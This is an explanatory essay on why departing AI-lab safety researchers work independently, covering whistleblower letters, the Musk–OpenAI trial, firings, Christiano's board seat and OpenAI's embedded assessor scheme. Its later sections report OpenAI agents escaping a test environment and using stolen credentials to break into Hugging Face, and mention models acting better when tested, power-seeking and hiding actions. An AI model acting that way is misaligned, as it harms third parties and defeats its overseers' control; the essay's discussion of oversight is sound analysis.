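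Fortune reported that less than two weeks after the brief, a group including former employees, Hinton and Lessig sent the attorneys general an open letter. Unlike the brief, the letter went to officials who could act on it. The link from the former employees to the outcome therefore rates as matching content. The former employees were probably one of several groups urging the two attorneys general to do what they were already moving towards.

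Musk's case reached trial in 2026, but the jury never ruled on the promises that the twelve former employees had described. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued after a three-year deadline. That finding depended on when Musk should have realised that he had a case. The former employees had no special knowledge of this, though they knew what OpenAI had told its staff.

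Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified at the trial, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* judged that the most damaging evidence was a 2017 entry in the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The entry was about whether the company could honestly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure. A court can order a company's executives to hand over papers like that, which former staff can't lawfully take with them when they leave.

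### New letters and testimony in 2026

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew a faster political response than anything in 2024. Within two days, BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for new rules after his warning. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". The speaker of New York's city council then invited Coxon to testify on October 5 alongside representatives of AI companies, while the council considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

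In these cases, a former employee directly drew politicians' attention, but no law has resulted yet. None of the main proposals in Congress had passed by early December, according to Transformer.

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders. They warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both could be true, since enforcing a reasonable rule can still frighten other staff. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, took the firings as a warning against leaving oversight to the companies in *The White House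 wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

About three weeks later, twenty House Democrats raised the dismissals with Altman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists. The objection that former staff describe an outdated version of the company hardly applies here, because the three researchers had worked at OpenAI until days before they wrote. But they had not chosen to become independent, and it is too early to say what they will do with that independence.

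### Who could afford to sign?

The Right to Warn signatures show why this work suited people without an employer. Six of the eight signatories who had left the labs gave their names, but only one of the five who still worked at a lab did. He was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and most of the attention the letter drew went to OpenAI. The numbers are very small, but they are consistent with current staff fearing for their jobs.

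Having no employer also makes a signatory harder to dismiss. OpenAI could answer the 2025 brief partly by mentioning that some of the twelve worked for a competitor, but that reply would not have worked against Adler or Ngo. The work also didn't need much money, since Lessig represented the Right to Warn group for free.

The signatories still took financial and legal risks. Markov told Fortune that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. The same was true of any other signatory who still held shares, which makes it hard to argue that they signed for the money. Former staff also remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and anyone who misjudges what is confidential could be sued without a company's lawyers to defend them.

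Critics who reveal no secrets can still face legal bills. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, including Encode, for documents about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, which was a fair question about some of them. An organisation can spread the cost of responding across its donors, but an individual living on savings would have to use them to pay a lawyer.

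## Why they did not return to industry or join a nonprofit

People who resign from a lab often explain why they left, but seldom why they turned down the jobs they could have taken next. Their later careers are a partial check on what they said. The twelve former OpenAI employees behind the 2025 amicus brief are useful to count because Goldman published all their names and nobody chose them based on their later careers.

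| Position | Signatories | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Richard Ngo | 1 | 8% |
| Running their own organisation | Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo | 2 | 17% |
| At an existing nonprofit, university or government body | Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton | 3 | 25% |
| At an AI company | Todor Markov | 1 | 8% |
| Unknown | Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jeffrey Wu | 5 | 42% |

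"Unknown" means the table has no recent evidence about the person, who may well have a job. Campbell went to Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and Chowdhury went to Transluce, which investigates how AI models behave. The entries for Campbell, Chowdhury and Markov date from 2025, so any of these three people may have changed jobs since.

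Of the seven people with a known position, only Ngo is still independent. Most were independent only between jobs. Adler and Kokotajlo each worked alone for a time before founding something, and Campbell took a break before her next job.

Because the table covers twelve people, moving one person to another row changes a share by about eight points. For example, Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, but Paul Christiano founded it. Counting Hilton as running his own organisation would raise that row from 17% to 25%. The shares also depend on the date used, since Adler was still independent when he signed the brief.

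The five unknowns could change the proportion much more, since half the group would be independent if all five were. That is unlikely, because OpenAI mentioned more than one signatory at Anthropic in its reply to the brief, and Goldman placed only Markov there, so at least one of the five was probably there too.

All twelve came from OpenAI, so the count is weak evidence about people who leave Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Signing also meant publicly opposing OpenAI. Anyone who hoped to return there, or whose new employer worked with it, had a good reason not to sign, so the table probably understates how many departing staff go to AI companies.

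A different list of departing staff supports that suspicion. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists ten people who had left that year. Only two of them, Markov and Wu, later signed the brief. At least four of the ten went on to AI companies. Jan Leike, Markov and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

### From about 30 people to about 16

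According to the same article, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 were left by August 2024.

Kokotajlo knew the teams well, but he had resigned in April, so he presumably relied on friends for the later months. It is also unclear who belongs in the group, because some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. If his count of those who remained was off by three, the loss could be from 37% to 57%. OpenAI's statement to Goldman included no figure of its own.

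Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". He suspected many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them. His estimate also lacks a comparison with departures from the rest of the company. AI researchers change jobs often, and when a team loses its leaders, as Leike and Sutskever's did in May, others tend to follow.

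The estimate counts people who left OpenAI, and several of them went straight to a competitor. Even if it is accurate, it is better evidence that they were unhappy with one company than that they wanted to leave the industry.

### Reasons to stay out of the labs

Changing companies is least likely to solve complaints about publication review, since all the frontier labs have some form of it. Brundage gave it as a reason for leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. The anonymous employee who spoke to Transformer described much the same thing, and all three worked at OpenAI.

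Labs tolerate some alarming statements, such as Evan Hubinger's about extinction. But a general warning like his may be easier to make than a specific criticism of the company's next product, and Brundage wanted to write about policies that would bind his employer.

Bias is harder to notice in oneself. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view at a company and the incentives of its staff shape what they consider reasonable. He argued that this is why it is unsurprising that each company concludes humanity would benefit if that company won the race to AGI. A safety researcher who accepts that conclusion will find it hard to recommend a delay that lets a competitor get ahead.

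Leaving does not completely remove this pressure, because outsiders have colleagues and incentives too. The well-known AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think that people worried about AGI exaggerate the danger. A former employee whose friends worry about AGI and whose grant comes from an effective altruist donor may be under just as much pressure as before, in the other direction.

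Distrust of a company's leaders is a stronger reason to leave that company than to leave the industry. Markov was working at Anthropic when he accused Sam Altman of lying to staff. Kokotajlo's distrust went further. He had begun to think about leaving OpenAI before the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. Three board members who focused on AGI safety then lost their seats, and Kokotajlo felt that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were consolidating power.

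Kokotajlo also thought the company had abandoned the purpose of his job. As he described the plan in 2022, OpenAI and others would test for the long-term risks of AGI and promise what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use those promises as a template. When OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he called it "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, a position many people sincerely hold, but Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote that its complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

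He said that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference, but that he regretted not leaving sooner. He did not conclude that safety people should never work at a lab.

Some people leave because their job disappears. Campbell had worked closely with Brundage on policy research. After he resigned and OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, she told colleagues she no longer saw a place for her kind of work there. Changes at the company over the previous year had also unsettled her. Someone in her position might go back if a lab rebuilt the team, but someone who distrusts the chief executive probably wouldn't.

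### Reasons not to join a nonprofit

Former lab staff say much less about why they avoid nonprofits. Their likely reasons must be inferred mostly from their circumstances and a few remarks, so they are less certain than the reasons for leaving a lab.

A nonprofit usually hires people for a programme it has already chosen. Apollo Research, for example, has committed six staff for four months to a study of whether OpenAI's models undermine human control. An employee on that team who became more interested in another question, such as how governments could verify a treaty, would have to finish the study first and then persuade Apollo to fund the new work. Ngo wanted to avoid this sort of pressure.

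Senior people at a nonprofit are likely to spend much of their time managing, because a former head of a lab team has experience that small organisations lack. Brundage and Adler both became founders, presumably by choice. But a director has to recruit staff and raise money for their salaries every year, which leaves less time for research. Working alone avoids most of that work.

Donors are another worry. A nonprofit employee does not usually have to ask for money, but can still harm the whole organisation by publishing something a major donor dislikes. An independent researcher with a grant who does the same risks only their own income.

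The job may also not exist. For example, Ngo, the only signatory in the table who is known to be independent, had accepted a post at Resolution before it withdrew the offer. If one dispute had gone differently, he would have been in the nonprofit row. He did prefer independence, but not strongly enough to refuse a suitable post.

When Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, she planned to rest, read and talk to people about the gaps in AI safety before committing herself. Her questions included what to do about possible AI sentience and how people might cooperate with AI systems that have something like goals. She had already worked on digital sentience at OpenAI and was grateful that the company had supported research others might find slightly weird.

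Eleos works on these questions, so Campbell gave up little or nothing by accepting a fixed agenda, and she gained colleagues who had chosen the same unusual subject. Someone with a more common interest, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, has more employers to choose from, but each may have its own methods and priorities. Campbell's short break also shows that a person may be without an employer because they are still choosing one, not because they have decided against institutions.

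### The case for working inside

Insiders can act before the public knows there is a decision to make. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, counts more than 17,000 actions by the agents over one weekend.

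The campaigners list the decisions OpenAI's employees made: how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do on discovering that models were working together to escape, and how soon to resume training after a partial repair. Adler or Brundage could have written a good essay about any of these choices, but only after the attack.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) turns this into a general argument. Outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using a dangerous model internally for months, during which it could run without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and nobody can learn about those by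 prompting the finished product. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, a problem Adler encountered with ScubaGPT.

Apollo has an interest in getting the access it argues for, but its reasoning does not depend on trusting Apollo, because the attack on Hugging Face did come from a model in testing. The attack also weakens the case for working inside a lab, because OpenAI had safety staff at the time and they did not prevent it. Being present for a company's decisions helps only if the people in charge listen or if safety staff have the power to stop the work.

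Leike judged that he could find better conditions at another lab. When he joined Anthropic in May 2024, he said he would continue the mission of OpenAI's Superalignment team. He planned to work on ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check, on automating alignment research, and on weak-to-strong generalisation. In weak-to-strong experiments, a weaker model trains a stronger one, to simulate how people may one day have to train AI more capable than themselves. These experiments are more informative when the stronger model is close to the best available, so Leike had much more to lose by working alone than Ngo did.

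When Leike left OpenAI, he complained about its priorities and a shortage of computing power. Another company might do better on both, so his move to Anthropic is consistent with those complaints. Ngo's objection that alignment research speeds up the race would still apply there. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often Leike has changed a decision at Anthropic, because there is little to see when a company quietly avoids a risk.

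### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Christiano gained authority over a lab without becoming its employee. On September 9, 2026, he confirmed in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the board of the OpenAI nonprofit and would serve on its Safety and Security Committee.

He joined OpenAI even though he thought the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices in particular. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures were meant to show how big he thinks the problem is, and did not claim that they came from a precise model.

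Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of this research within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once that happens, better AI produces more and better AI researchers, which improve AI further. He thought six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in nearly a decade. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

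If he is right about how fast AI will improve, most independent work is too slow. A law can take years to pass, and a research programme like Ngo's may take longer. A committee that oversees a frontier lab could act in days. Christiano's committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). People who expect AI to improve more gradually have less reason to accept this argument, since they expect to have time to persuade legislators and the public.

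Control over releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model. To prevent a similar incident, the committee would need OpenAI's staff to tell it about risky tests at the planning stage. Christiano will also be one of several members.

Christiano still sees a role for outsiders. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and its competitors by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which someone outside the labs has to verify. His career also suggests that leaving a lab need not end a person's influence there, since OpenAI gave him this authority more than five years after he left. But few former staff can expect the same. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and was already one of the best-known people in the field.

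### Three dismissals and an outside investigator

Outsiders learn a lot from talking to people who still work at the labs, and these conversations became riskier when OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Korbak in autumn 2026. Some of the information OpenAI accused them of mishandling may have gone to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

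Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason, but had given him no further details. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

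OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not tell Chan what information the three had shared, so nobody outside can judge whether they were careless with secrets or were doing their jobs in a way that embarrassed the company. A lab does have secrets worth protecting, such as details of a security weakness that an attacker could use.

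Whether or not it is justified, the fear the three described could spread to conversations with outsiders. Talking to a former colleague who has no official role must seem riskier than talking to an approved investigator. Independent researchers rely heavily on friendships with former colleagues to know which questions matter, so they could lose much of their understanding of the labs even though the rules don't apply to them.

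### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's new scheme for outside assessors offers more access than any independent researcher has, but on conditions that some former lab staff would dislike. In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent assessors would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Later that month the company set out four areas and seven principles for their work, which include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16 it announced agreements with four organisations.

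| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
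| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They will have access to at least one internal model, the reasoning that models write out before answering, and many records of earlier training and tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. The team has to request access to anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

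OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Someone who left a lab to escape publication review would therefore face it again, though in a milder form, because Transluce controls the rest of the text and may say publicly when a restriction has affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report, so Christiano should be able to read the material removed from the public version.

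Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes stronger criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said only two of the assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee the company has not pre-approved.

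OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the scheme fell short of Altman's pledge. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could prevent a firm conclusion.

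Conflict-of-interest rules directly affect former lab staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the scheme's protocols, the same two measures Brundage and his co-authors had recommended for auditors. An assessor who owns OpenAI shares, or hopes for a job there, has a motive to judge the company leniently.

Recent leavers know best where to look, but these rules make them wait while their knowledge goes out of date. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. It could reasonably object to someone with a large shareholding. It might also be tempted to count public criticism as a conflict, which would be a problem for anyone who had signed the 2025 brief, including Chowdhury.

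An individual cannot take part alone, since all four agreements are with organisations. Lena, the invented researcher who tests models for biological dangers, would have to join one of those organisations, work on its questions and pass OpenAI's screening. Otherwise she can keep her own agenda and keep testing whatever models the developers let her use.
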